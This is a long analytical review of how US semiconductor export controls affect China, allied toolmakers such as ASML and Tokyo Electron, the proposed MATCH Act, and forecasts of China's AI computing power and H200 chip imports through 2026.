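These executives were speaking to investors, who dislike surprises even more than bad news. A warning prepares investors for slower growth and lets the company blame others for it. Alibaba also plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it benefits if investors think highly of T-Head's chips. Tencent has a stake in the chipmaker Enflame. Beijing wants companies to use Chinese chips, which gives both firms another reason to praise them. Lau's admission that training would take longer is more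 credible than Wu's praise for T-Head, because it could hurt Tencent's share price.

AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, says that Tencent, which had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips, is considering moving up to half of its 2027 budget for Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. The companies have not decided how much to move, and Chinese chipmakers cannot meet all the demand. Three sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to grow more slowly.

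The same report says that the start-up Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot has warned that the time between major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. It links both to the November rule. But Z.AI's delay became public within about two weeks of the rule, when existing data centres still had most of their 90 days to obtain a licence. Suppliers may have cut off customers early to be safe, or the model may already have been late. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Chinese companies were scrambling for overseas computing power before the rule.

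Some suppliers and lenders reacted quickly. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia, and that banks paused work on a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. In China, buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips. An analyst they interviewed expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent computing power from competitors, while Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu have their own data centres.

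Because of this difference, the time between releases should grow more at the start-ups than at the large companies if the rule causes delays. Testing this requires a fixed definition of a release. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K3 about twelve weeks apart in 2026, but its own six-month figure counts only major versions. The comparison would also be imperfect if the large companies profited from renting scarce chips to the start-ups. Even if Moonshot's release cycle doubled, the change would not be visible before the second half of 2027.

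Chinese state media have also published some pessimistic views. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes a telecoms expert who says that the gap in top models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters are expensive. The expert expects China to do better at making AI affordable. The newspaper normally stresses China's progress, so this concession deserves some weight.

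### Where developers use Chinese models

Export controls may also affect whose models the rest of the world builds on. Chinese companies release many of their best models with open weights, which anyone can run on their own hardware and train further. Alibaba published more than 100 such models from its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024. A Chinese company short of inference chips has a reason to release a model this way, because foreign users then supply the computing power to run it.

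The best evidence of use outside China comes from the United States. *U.S. Technological Containment* traces Chinese and American models through GitHub projects, scientific papers and patents. American and Chinese developers adopted new open models at similar rates just after release, but adoption levelled off sooner in the United States. Researchers in the two countries used Chinese open models about equally often. Company researchers used models from both countries, with a modest preference for those from their own.

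American patents, by contrast, often mention models such as Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's ChatGPT, but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. The study suggests that companies use the Chinese models but avoid saying so in legal documents. The usual 18-month delay before applications are published could be part of the explanation, since most of those visible in mid-2026 dated from January 2025 or earlier, when DeepSeek was just becoming well known.

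The study also looks for a link between American policy and the use of open models. Around major policy events, developers made more copies of language-model projects to work on. The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week for projects associated with China and 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference of 0.131 is about one extra copy of each project every eight weeks. Other factors could explain this result. ChatGPT appeared less than two months after the October 2022 rule and made developers everywhere more interested in language models, and Beijing had promoted open-source software for years.

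For other countries, researchers would need figures on downloads, on the models that local developers build from the originals, and on which models companies run. Download figures are the easiest to obtain but the least reliable, because one company may download a model thousands of times automatically while another downloads it once and serves millions of people. A model running on a private server leaves no public record.

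A country can use Chinese models without depending on Chinese chips. AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that data centres outside China relied overwhelmingly on Western chips, and that the only known plan to install Huawei's Ascend chips abroad, a deal for 3,000 in Malaysia, had been retracted. If a Malaysian company ran Qwen on Nvidia hardware, it could count as a Chinese success in a study of models but an American one in a study of chips.

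### Controls on AI models

The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have banned exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models to American adversaries. BIS never enforced it, so there are no licence decisions or violations to study.

The ban would have been hard to evaluate even if it had been in force. Companies earn money from closed models by keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access, so legal exports of those weights to China were probably close to zero already. The ban would also not have prevented distillation, which requires only a model's answers. Its main effect might have been on where American companies stored their weights abroad. Researchers could use records of any transfers between January and May 2025 to check whether companies prepared for the rule, but companies do not publish those records.

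The government used its powers more forcefully in June 2026. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article calls the result a licensing system in practice, although a presidential order the same month had described the government's early access to new models as voluntary.

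Nineteen days is long enough to measure how customers reacted. Suppose a group of foreign companies sent 10 per cent of their requests to Chinese models before the withdrawal, 16 per cent during it and 11 per cent afterwards. The immediate effect would be an increase of 6 percentage points, of which at most 1 point would have lasted. The episode is much too short to show any effect on model quality, since a large training run takes months.

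Other events make even a lasting change hard to attribute to the withdrawal. Anthropic had released its flagship model, Fable 5, in the same month, so monthly figures would combine the effects of the launch and the withdrawal. OpenAI's customers are a poor comparison group because the government had also limited OpenAI's new model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, fifteen days after the withdrawn models returned, so any later move to Chinese models might reflect K3's quality instead.

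Researchers would need daily figures on use, by model and country, and a list of which customers lost access and when. AI companies and cloud providers hold this information but have little reason to share it. Contracts would be more useful for detecting a structural effect. A customer who returned to Anthropic in July may still have decided to keep a second supplier or an open-weight model in reserve, and researchers would see this only when contracts came up for renewal.

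## Allied governments and their chip-tool makers

American controls on chipmaking tools achieve little if China can buy similar machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries adopted their own export rules within a year of the October 2022 American rule. In late 2026 Congress was considering a bill that would apply American law to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers unless their governments tightened those rules, and the Dutch government was trying to stop the bill. The dispute is well documented, but there is little evidence so far that allied firms are replacing American technology.

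### What counts as a technology tie

Researchers can observe a technology tie between two countries in their export rules, trade in parts, research, standards and investment. The speeds below are rough.

| Indicator | What to count | Usual speed | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | Share of applications to sell to China that the ally refuses | Weeks to months | Firms do not apply when they expect a refusal |
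| Matching rules | Months between an American rule and the ally's version | Months to years | A government may match only to avoid a penalty |
| Investment | Factories and company stakes in each other's countries | One to several years | Subsidies and tariffs |
| Purchases of American parts | American share of the value of a foreign machine | Several years | American suppliers that move production abroad |
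| Joint research | Shared projects and patents | Several years | Projects that began before the dispute |
| Shared standards | Technical specifications that firms in both countries use | Often a decade | Firms keep a standard out of habit |

Ministers' statements appear within days, but they commit a government to very little, so they belong in a separate record from laws, licences and contracts. Toolmakers are slow to change which parts they buy because they have to test a new part in their own machines and then in their customers' factories, so they may keep buying American parts for years after deciding to replace them.

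### Dutch and Japanese rules since 2019

The Netherlands acted before Washington had a general rule on chipmaking tools. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that in 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Chinese chipmakers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, an older type that uses longer-wavelength light. They can still make advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascends, by exposing each wafer several times, but this costs more and causes more failures.

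After October 2022, the Biden administration persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to overhaul their export controls. CSIS notes that the new rules did not fully align with the American ones.

| American step | Allied step | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Tool rules, October 2022 | Japanese equipment rule, July 2023 | 9 months |
| Tool rules, October 2022 | Dutch DUV rule, September 2023 | 11 months |
| Limits on ASML's NXT:1980Di machine, October 2023 | Dutch licence requirement for the same machine, September 2024 | 11 months |
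| Limits on servicing advanced Chinese plants, October 2022 | No full match by December 2026 | 50 months so far |

The average delay is about 10 months in the first three rows, but at least 20 months if the unmatched rule on servicing is included. The higher average grows every month until allies match that rule. Leaving the rule out would give the false impression that allies reliably follow within a year.

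Adopting rules like the American ones can also let an ally keep decisions about its own companies, which gives it a reason to do so whether or not it agrees with them. Before September 2024, ASML needed Washington's permission to ship the NXT:1980Di to some Chinese plants, and afterwards it applied to The Hague. In December 2024, the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools but exempted countries such as the Netherlands and Japan that could impose such controls themselves (Suri, 2026, *The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*).

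### Sales to China by ASML and Tokyo Electron

| Period | China's share of ASML's sales | Share of its machine sales only |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2023 | 8% | – |
| Third quarter of 2023 | 46% | – |
| 2023 | 29% | – |
| 2024 | 36% | 41% |
| 2025 | – | 33% |

The middle column comes from Caixin Global (2026) and the right-hand column from Zacks' *ASML's Revenue Mix is Changing*. The columns differ because ASML also earns money from servicing and upgrades. Some of the 2023 figures may cover machines only, so the rise from 2023 to 2024 could be 7 percentage points or as many as 12. China accounted for more than 40 per cent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the financial year to March 2024, up from about a quarter the year before.

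It would be easy to read the jump in 2023 as Dutch and Japanese firms defying Washington. But delayed orders can produce the same jump. Suppose a toolmaker can build 100 machines a year:

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| New orders from China | 30 | 20 |
| New orders from elsewhere | 120 | 30 |
| Machines shipped to China | 10 | 40 |
| Machines shipped elsewhere | 90 | 60 |
| China's share of shipments | 10% | 40% |

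In the first year, the firm serves its other customers first and leaves 20 Chinese orders unfilled. In the second year, the other customers order less, so the firm clears the Chinese backlog. China's share quadruples even though Chinese firms order fewer machines than before. Caixin Global attributes ASML's surge to a backlog of this kind. If a machine takes a year to arrive, customers ordered the machines that ASML delivered in the third quarter of 2023 before either government announced its rule.

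Stockpiling is the other likely cause. Order dates help distinguish it from a backlog, because customers place stockpiling orders after talk of a rule begins and backlogged orders before it. Stockpiled machines may also sit unused. CSIS favours stockpiling and cites an executive at the American toolmaker Lam Research who described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. It also found that the three largest American toolmakers' sales grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, with the 2024 figure an estimate. The same happened at ASML and the Japanese firms Tokyo Electron and Advantest. Since American firms had the same surge, a poor explanation for it is allied defiance, in which firms ship restricted machines without a licence or a government approves sales it had promised to refuse.

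Roughly half of the 2025 fall in China's share of ASML's machine sales came from higher sales to other customers, though Tom's Hardware attributes the fall to American and Dutch export rules. ASML had total sales of €32.7 billion that year, about three-quarters of them from machines. Its machine sales to China were roughly €8.1 billion, about 10 per cent less than the €8.9 billion of 2024. If Chinese customers had spent as much as in 2024, their share would still have dropped from 41 to about 36.5 per cent, because ASML sold more to other customers.

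These shares come from company accounts, so each machine is counted under the firm that sold it. In the customs data that Bonnet and colleagues used, it is counted under the place it was shipped from.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea is exposed to the controls mainly through its companies' factories in China. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips there and need American tools to maintain and upgrade the plants. In October 2023, BIS gave the plants open-ended permission to receive these tools. In August 2025, it announced that the permission would end that December, and it then issued licences for 2026 only.

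A yearly licence can change investment even if BIS always renews it. Suppose a Korean firm thinks renewal is 90 per cent likely each year and an upgrade takes five years to pay for itself. The chance of five renewals in a row is:

$$0.9^5 \approx 59\%$$

The firm might reasonably put the money into a plant in South Korea or the United States instead. In the records, this would look like a closer tie to Washington, and there would be no licence refusal.

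Korean firms have also shipped goods ahead of deadlines. Samsung legally rushed memory to China before the December 2024 controls took effect. A government's compliance with a rule is therefore a poor guide to how much its firms sold beforehand.

In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of companies that exporters need a permit to supply, six years after BIS listed Huawei and four and a half years after it listed SMIC. The delay makes the two governments' controls look further apart than they were, because the US foreign direct product rule had restricted TSMC's work for Huawei since 2020, as a Taiwanese rule would have.

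Washington has continued to pressure Taiwanese foundries. Reuters' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that two senators, one from each party, asked for tighter rules to keep firms such as TSMC from making advanced AI chips for foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The November 2026 rule moved in that direction by basing a foundry's checks partly on where a chip designer's parent company is headquartered.

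### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the U.S. House's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, to close the remaining gaps between American and allied tool controls. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* names ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon as its main targets. The House text sets this timetable from the day the bill becomes law:

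| Day | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | American officials begin talks with allied governments |
| 60 | They list the tools and Chinese factories that the act covers |
| 90 | They brief Congress on which allies have not adopted the controls |
| 150 | They certify that all allies have matched, or extend American rules to the exports of those that have not |
| 240 | Latest deadline if they use a single national security waiver |

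The tools include all immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by placing water between the lens and the wafer. Allies would have to refuse licences for these machines throughout China and stop nearly all shipments to the covered factories. They would also have to end servicing there, which under the bill includes software updates, training and remote advice. If an ally later weakened its rules, American controls would return. The act would expire after five years.

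The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) has the same 150-day deadline but relies more on diplomacy. It states that the best way to align controls is to reach an agreement with allies, aided by positive incentives. Before extending American rules to an ally, officials would have to certify that talks had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. The bill names five Chinese chip companies that it says deserve comprehensive controls, while the House text names 15, most of them toolmakers or their suppliers.

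Both texts exempt existing plants in China that remain foreign-owned, which would protect the current Korean factories but not new ones. However, the House text also covers facilities of any company that has a joint development agreement with a Chinese toolmaker, with no stated exception for foreign owners. A Korean chipmaker that helped a Chinese supplier develop a tool might therefore lose its protection.

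A softened version is now part of the annual defence bill, whose text a senior House Republican released on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported that the House could vote within the week. Chris McGuire, the former White House official, told them the new version would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. Earlier that day, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, thought the proposal too broad and said it might be delayed until the next year. The proposal's inclusion in the House text makes a delay less likely, but both chambers still have to pass the bill.

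The deadlines would create a new measurement problem because they could raise ASML's sales to China in 2027, before the rules meant to stop those sales take effect. If the president signed the original House text at the end of December 2026, American rules would start to apply to Dutch machines between late May and late August 2027. Chinese chipmakers would have five to eight months to buy as many machines as they could, and the bill mentions this risk of stockpiling.

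### Responses to the bill

| Date in 2026 | Who | Action | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Chinese State Council | Issued regulations that allow countermeasures against foreign laws with extraterritorial reach | Decision |
| November | Dutch foreign ministry | Called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" | Statement |
| 25 November | Dutch foreign minister, in Beijing | Said that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions | Statement |
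| 30 November | EU trade commissioner | Said that allies must agree on controls and not impose them | Statement |
| By 2 December | Dutch prime minister | Called the bill "extremely unwise" | Statement |
| Early December | Dutch parliament | Wrote to Congress | Formal act without legal force |
| 9–10 December | Dutch trade minister | Planned talks in Washington | Plan |

Most of these entries come from People's Daily's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an obvious interest in a quarrel between Washington and its allies, but Dutch outlets report several of the same remarks. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) also reports that the prime minister is seeking European support against the bill. In its letter, the parliament warns of damage to the technological advantage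 Washington wants to protect. The ministry's remark appears in Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026).

China's entry is the only legal decision in the table. Every European entry is an attempt to influence a bill before it passes, and governments usually object most loudly when they think they can still win. They have some reason to think so, since the law firm Morrison Foerster recalls that BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and American allies. The Netherlands gave way in 2019 and 2023, so its objections in December 2026 are weak evidence of what it would do once the act was law.

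Critics also fault the Dutch government for having given in to Washington for years. IO+ reports that they point to the exemptions American companies keep receiving, such as Nvidia's permission to sell advanced chips to China in return for giving Washington a quarter of the proceeds. A study of alignment should record these exemptions too, because the gap between American and allied rules can also close when Washington loosens its own.

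ASML says the bill would backfire. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster, according to Stanciuc. The same month, its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told investors not to worry about those rivals. Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026) reports that he said they had made little progress and lacked drive. The two remarks are compatible if Chinese firms lack drive because their customers can still buy from ASML, but each also suits its audience. John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, predicts instead that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out.

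Estimates of ASML's possible loss vary with what they include. Servicing in China brings in $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year. Suri puts the total loss at up to $8 billion, and IO+ at up to $9 billion. ASML would lose that much only if it could not sell the same machines to anyone else. It has started to discuss orders for 2030, so it may be able to give some Chinese customers' places in the queue to others, though buyers of its newest EUV machines will not necessarily want more of the older DUV type.

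The effect on China is just as uncertain. More than 300 of ASML's DUV machines are thought to be running in Chinese factories, and they need frequent maintenance. Suri expects the machines to wear down over time if servicing is banned. Critics of the bill reply that Chinese engineers would take the machines apart, modify them and learn to copy them. Researchers could help to settle this by measuring the factories' output a year or two after a ban, provided they could separate the effect of worn machines from the effect of shortages of other supplies.

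Beijing's countermeasures could make it impossible for ASML to obey both American and Chinese law. Under new Chinese decrees, foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions could face heavy penalties. If American law required ASML to refuse to repair a machine in Shanghai, China could punish the company for refusing.

### Malaysia, Singapore and other countries newly under licensing

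In November 2026 BIS also began to require licences for advanced AI chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Malaysia had already helped with enforcement by requiring export permits and seizing servers, and Singapore had helped by taking part in the Megaspeed inspection. The rule covered both countries despite their help, which may make other governments less willing to cooperate.

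Companies reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite press reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt AI server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. These reports concern private dealings, and some of the halts may end once BIS starts to issue licences.

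The rule's exemption for companies with American headquarters could have a slower effect. If Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence and a Malaysian operator cannot, American companies may come to own a growing share of the country's data centres. Investment data would then show Malaysia more closely tied to the United States, even if its own firms were looking for other suppliers. Orders for Huawei's chips would be an early sign that they were looking, because Huawei has sold almost none abroad. But a lack of orders would not prove that they wanted to stay with Nvidia, since Huawei cannot yet make enough chips for customers in China.

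### Removing American parts

A foreign toolmaker could try to escape American jurisdiction by replacing the American parts in its machines. Its incentive to do so depends on the de minimis threshold. Suppose a Japanese machine sells for $10 million and contains $3 million of controlled American parts, or 30 per cent. Under the usual 25 per cent limit, the maker could replace $600,000 of those parts, which would lower the American share to 24 per cent and take the machine outside that rule.

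The MATCH Act would lower the threshold to zero, so replacing only some of the parts would achieve nothing. Even replacing all $3 million might not be enough, because the bill also covers any machine containing a chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, which describes almost every modern chip. Complete replacement would be very valuable but close to impossible, because the maker would need control electronics from a supply chain with no American tools or software.

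Suri writes that ASML can either redesign its machines to remove American technology or lose its Chinese sales, but calls redesign extremely challenging. Some of that technology is ASML's own, because a company it owns in California makes light sources for the machines. The best-documented effort to remove American technology is by the Chinese memory maker YMTC, but YMTC buys tools, so its effort is evidence about Chinese customers rather than allied toolmakers.

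Researchers could check whether ASML is replacing American parts by comparing American exports of lithography parts to the Netherlands with ASML's sales. If those exports fell from €20 to €15 for every €100 of sales, ASML might be replacing them. The same fall would occur if an American supplier moved its factory to Europe, so researchers would also need to know who owned the factories. Opening up machines from different years and tracing their parts would give better evidence, but few people outside the industry can do this.

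European plans for technological independence are even harder to interpret. France and the Netherlands hosted a technology summit on 2 December, and some analysts want Europe to build its own market for advanced chips because ASML sells almost nothing there. Suri cites the Dutch government's seizure of control at the chipmaker Nexperia as a sign that the country values its autonomy, but Nexperia's owner was Chinese. A policy of independence can reduce ties with China, the United States or both, and researchers will be able to tell which only from the contracts that follow.

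### Whether controls bind allies or push them away

One view is that export controls draw allies together. Governments that once made separate decisions now restrict similar machines, share intelligence about smuggling and depend on each other's enforcement. The record of allies matching American controls since 2019 fits this view. The other view is that allies comply because they have to and are preparing for a time when they no longer must. The anger over the MATCH Act fits this second view, as does the fact that American suppliers who lost Chinese customers did not win noticeably more business in allied countries.

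The allies' rules and protests cannot show whether they share Washington's purpose or are yielding to its pressure, because a willing ally and a reluctant one under threat would pass much the same laws. The two should behave differently when the pressure eases. If Washington relaxed a tool control and the Netherlands and Japan kept theirs, that would be strong evidence of a shared purpose. If they dropped theirs within months, American pressure had probably kept those controls in place.

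Firms may also act differently from their governments. Evidence of hedging would be a toolmaker paying to test a European or Japanese part when a cheaper American one was available, or a customer outside China asking for machines free of American content. New long-term contracts with American suppliers, signed after the MATCH Act had passed, would be evidence against hedging. Toolmakers plan machines years ahead, so neither kind of evidence is likely to be common before about 2029.

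The House bill's five-year limit would provide another test. If Congress passed that text in December 2026 and did not renew it, the American threat would lapse in December 2031, and allied governments would have to decide whether to keep refusing licences without it.

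## Forecasts and scenario models

Some of the most important effects of the export controls will not be visible before about 2030, so analysts use models to estimate them. A scenario model starts from assumptions, such as how strictly the US government enforces its rules, and calculates what would follow from them. Its results are not observed effects of the controls. A forecast predicts what will happen, so anyone can check it later. For example, far fewer Nvidia H200 chips reached China in 2026 than one forecaster expected, mainly because the Chinese government held up imports.

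### Two policies and the gap in computing power

In December 2026 Rhodium Group compared two policies that Washington might follow until 2030. Under a "transactional" policy, Chinese firms would rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington would enforce its limits on renting, crack down on smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 chips.

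The researchers measured the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms. They calculated the 2030 gap under each policy twice, assuming slow and then fast growth in Chinese chip production.

| Policy | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030, slow Chinese growth | Ratio in 2030, fast Chinese growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
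| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In the short run, American policy matters more. Strict enforcement raises the ratio from 6 to 12 in 2027, while the transactional policy leaves it at 7. Chinese factories can't expand fast enough to change either figure much by then.

Rhodium Group calls Chinese production the dominant variable towards the end of the strict scenario, where it decides whether the ratio is 17 or 5. But American policy matters about as much in 2030, which is easier to see in amounts than in ratios. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power in every case. Chinese firms would then have:

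| Policy | Slow Chinese growth | Fast Chinese growth | Added by fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 20 | 33 | 13 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 | 14 |
| Added by the looser policy | 14 | 13 | – |

Fast growth in production and the looser policy each give China another 13 or 14 units, so Chinese production matters very little in 2027 but about as much as American policy by 2030. The ratio's drop from 17 to 5 looks much more dramatic than its drop from 5 to 3 because the ratio is very large when the Chinese total is small.

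These figures also bear on the claim that controls build up a rival. China would have 20 units in 2030 under strict enforcement with fast growth in Chinese production, and also under the transactional policy with slow growth. So even if controls were the only reason Chinese production grew fast, they would not leave China with more computing power in 2030 than the transactional policy would. The rounded ratios could hide a small difference, though, and controls might leave China with more after 2030, since a larger chip industry could keep growing.

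ChinaTalk's estimate that Chinese companies had 2.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 is a rough check on the doubling in 2027. Losing the million or so that they rent abroad would leave them with 1.8 million and raise a ratio of 6 to a little over 9. Enforcement cannot remove chips that smugglers have already delivered, so to reach 12, the American stock would also have to grow by nearly 30 per cent more than the Chinese one. This is plausible if new foreign supplies to China almost stop.

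The ratio is a poor measure of how far ahead American AI developers are. It appears to count chips in the United States that Chinese firms rent on both sides, and it leaves out chips that American developers use abroad.

Rhodium Group treats the two policies as extremes and thinks an inconsistent mix of the two is more likely. Fear of Chinese retaliation could keep Washington from enforcing controls strictly, and the influence of technology executives in the White House varies. Either policy would first require the government to prevent chip smuggling and unregulated chip rentals. A Chinese firm that can rent chips from an unregulated operator in Malaysia has little reason to accept conditions from an American cloud company.

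### A complete break with China

ITIF's November 2025 model estimates what American chip companies would lose if they could sell nothing to China. Its first-year figures come from a few successive multiplications. The industry job losses in the table are calculated by assuming that employment falls in proportion to revenue, which reproduces ITIF's published totals of over 80,000 industry jobs and almost 500,000 other jobs lost.

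| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| China's chip purchases in 2024 | 24% of world sales of $630.5 billion | $151.3 billion |
| Sales that American firms lose | 50.7% of China's purchases | $76.7 billion |
| Research spending lost | 17.7% of the lost sales | $13.6 billion |
| Industry jobs lost | 24% of 345,000 | About 83,000 |
| Other American jobs lost | 5.7 for each industry job | About 474,000 |

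The researchers estimated who gains by removing American firms from the world market for each type of chip and dividing the lost sales among the remaining countries in proportion to their 2022 market shares. For instance, if American firms had half of a market, Korean firms 30 per cent and Chinese firms 20 per cent, Korean firms would get 60 per cent of the lost sales.

| Firms from | Yearly gain |
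|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Other countries | $5.3 billion |

This division assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule. In practice that rule is central to the controls, and it would stop many Taiwanese and Korean firms from taking over sales of advanced chips. For ordinary chips, the model probably underestimates Chinese firms' gains. It assigns them 12 per cent of the lost sales, in line with their small share of the world market, but Beijing would surely steer domestic orders to them.

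South Korea's estimated gain is probably too high for a different reason. Memory chips account for $16.1 billion of it. The model appears to apply American firms' average share of the Chinese market, about half, to every type of chip, including memory, where Samsung and SK Hynix are much stronger than their American competitors.

The United States still allows sales of most ordinary chips to China, and ITIF calls its scenario of a complete break hypothetical. ITIF also models partial breaks. If American firms lost a quarter of their Chinese sales, the first-year loss would be $19.2 billion. If they lost a tenth, which is ITIF's assumption for the Entity List, the loss would be $7.7 billion. Nvidia alone expected to lose about $8 billion in one quarter of 2025 when it could not sell the H20, so the Entity List case is a poor guide to what the chip rules can cost.

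The share of Chinese sales that American firms lose is an input to the model, and every other loss is proportional to it. The proportions are debatable too. The American suppliers that Crosignani and colleagues studied cut employment by 6.6 per cent when revenue fell by 8.6 per cent. At that rate, a complete break would eliminate about 64,000 industry jobs instead of 83,000. Some of the workers who lost those jobs, and some who lost the other 474,000, would also find work elsewhere.

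ITIF warns that American firms with smaller research budgets would eventually fall behind foreign competitors. That would be the most important structural effect, but the model does not calculate it. The estimated loss after five years is $83.6 billion, which equals what American firms would otherwise have earned in China, so it includes no sales lost elsewhere because of the cut in research.

The five-year figures also assume that American firms would lose a large part of the Chinese market by about 2029 even without further controls. If these firms lost half of their Chinese sales, they would have 15.7 per cent of the market, which implies a share of about 31 per cent with no break, compared with 51 per cent in 2024.

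ITIF wants fewer chip controls and gets some of its funding from technology companies, which is a reason to check its assumptions. However, some of those assumptions, such as the small gain for Chinese firms, weaken its case for fewer controls.

### How many H200s reached China

The January 2026 rule caps a company's H200 shipments to China at half of what it ships for use in the United States. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer*, published in March 2026 by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses past sales to estimate that the cap would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. This range is an estimate of what the rule could permit, not of how many chips would arrive.

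Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips during 2026, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to supply about 60 per cent of this, or roughly 480,000 H200s if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents and an H200 as one. Huawei chips made in China would supply about 25 per cent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and from Ascends that foreign factories made illegally for Huawei through intermediaries.

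The number of chips licensed was close to IFP's estimate. According to House committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), the Commerce Department approved 879,000 chips for Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026. Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million. The approvals include some AMD chips, so they don't match IFP's estimate exactly. Tencent's 150,000 chips exceeded the limit of 100,000 per company that James had reported.

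Deliveries were much slower. In February, a Commerce official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, the head of BIS still spoke of "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had then received about 10,000 each. Several large internet companies had about that many by November.

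Nvidia's accounts give a rough upper estimate of the number of chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At the $27,000 per chip that Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay, this comes to about 89,000 chips, some of which may not have reached the mainland. If "several" companies means three to six, the lower estimate is 30,000 to 60,000 chips.

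| Measure | Chips |
|---|---|
| Limit under the January rule, according to IFP | 787,000–1 million |
| Licensed from December 2025 through May 2026, including AMD's | 879,000 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in early November | About 600,000 |
| H200 imports in 2026 implied by Grunewald's forecast | About 480,000 |
| Sold to China in the quarter to 25 October | About 89,000 |
| Probably delivered to large companies in the mainland | 30,000–60,000 |

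On these figures, China received at most about a tenth of the licensed chips. Beijing was the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) attributes the stockpile to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology, even though Chinese companies wanted the chips. American testing and paperwork may have delayed the first shipments, but they cannot explain why chips that had already reached Hong Kong stayed there. Nvidia gave no reason when it stopped shipping in November.

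The size of the Hong Kong stockpile is less certain. At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter. The 600,000 figure comes from two unnamed people. It may be too high, or most of the chips may still belong to Nvidia or its partners.

Grunewald's forecast assumed that imports would depend mostly on what Washington allowed and what Chinese companies would buy. This was reasonable in the spring. According to IFP, Nvidia had stopped making H200s in early March while it waited for a decision from Beijing, but Jensen Huang announced later that month that the company had the approvals it needed and would resume production.

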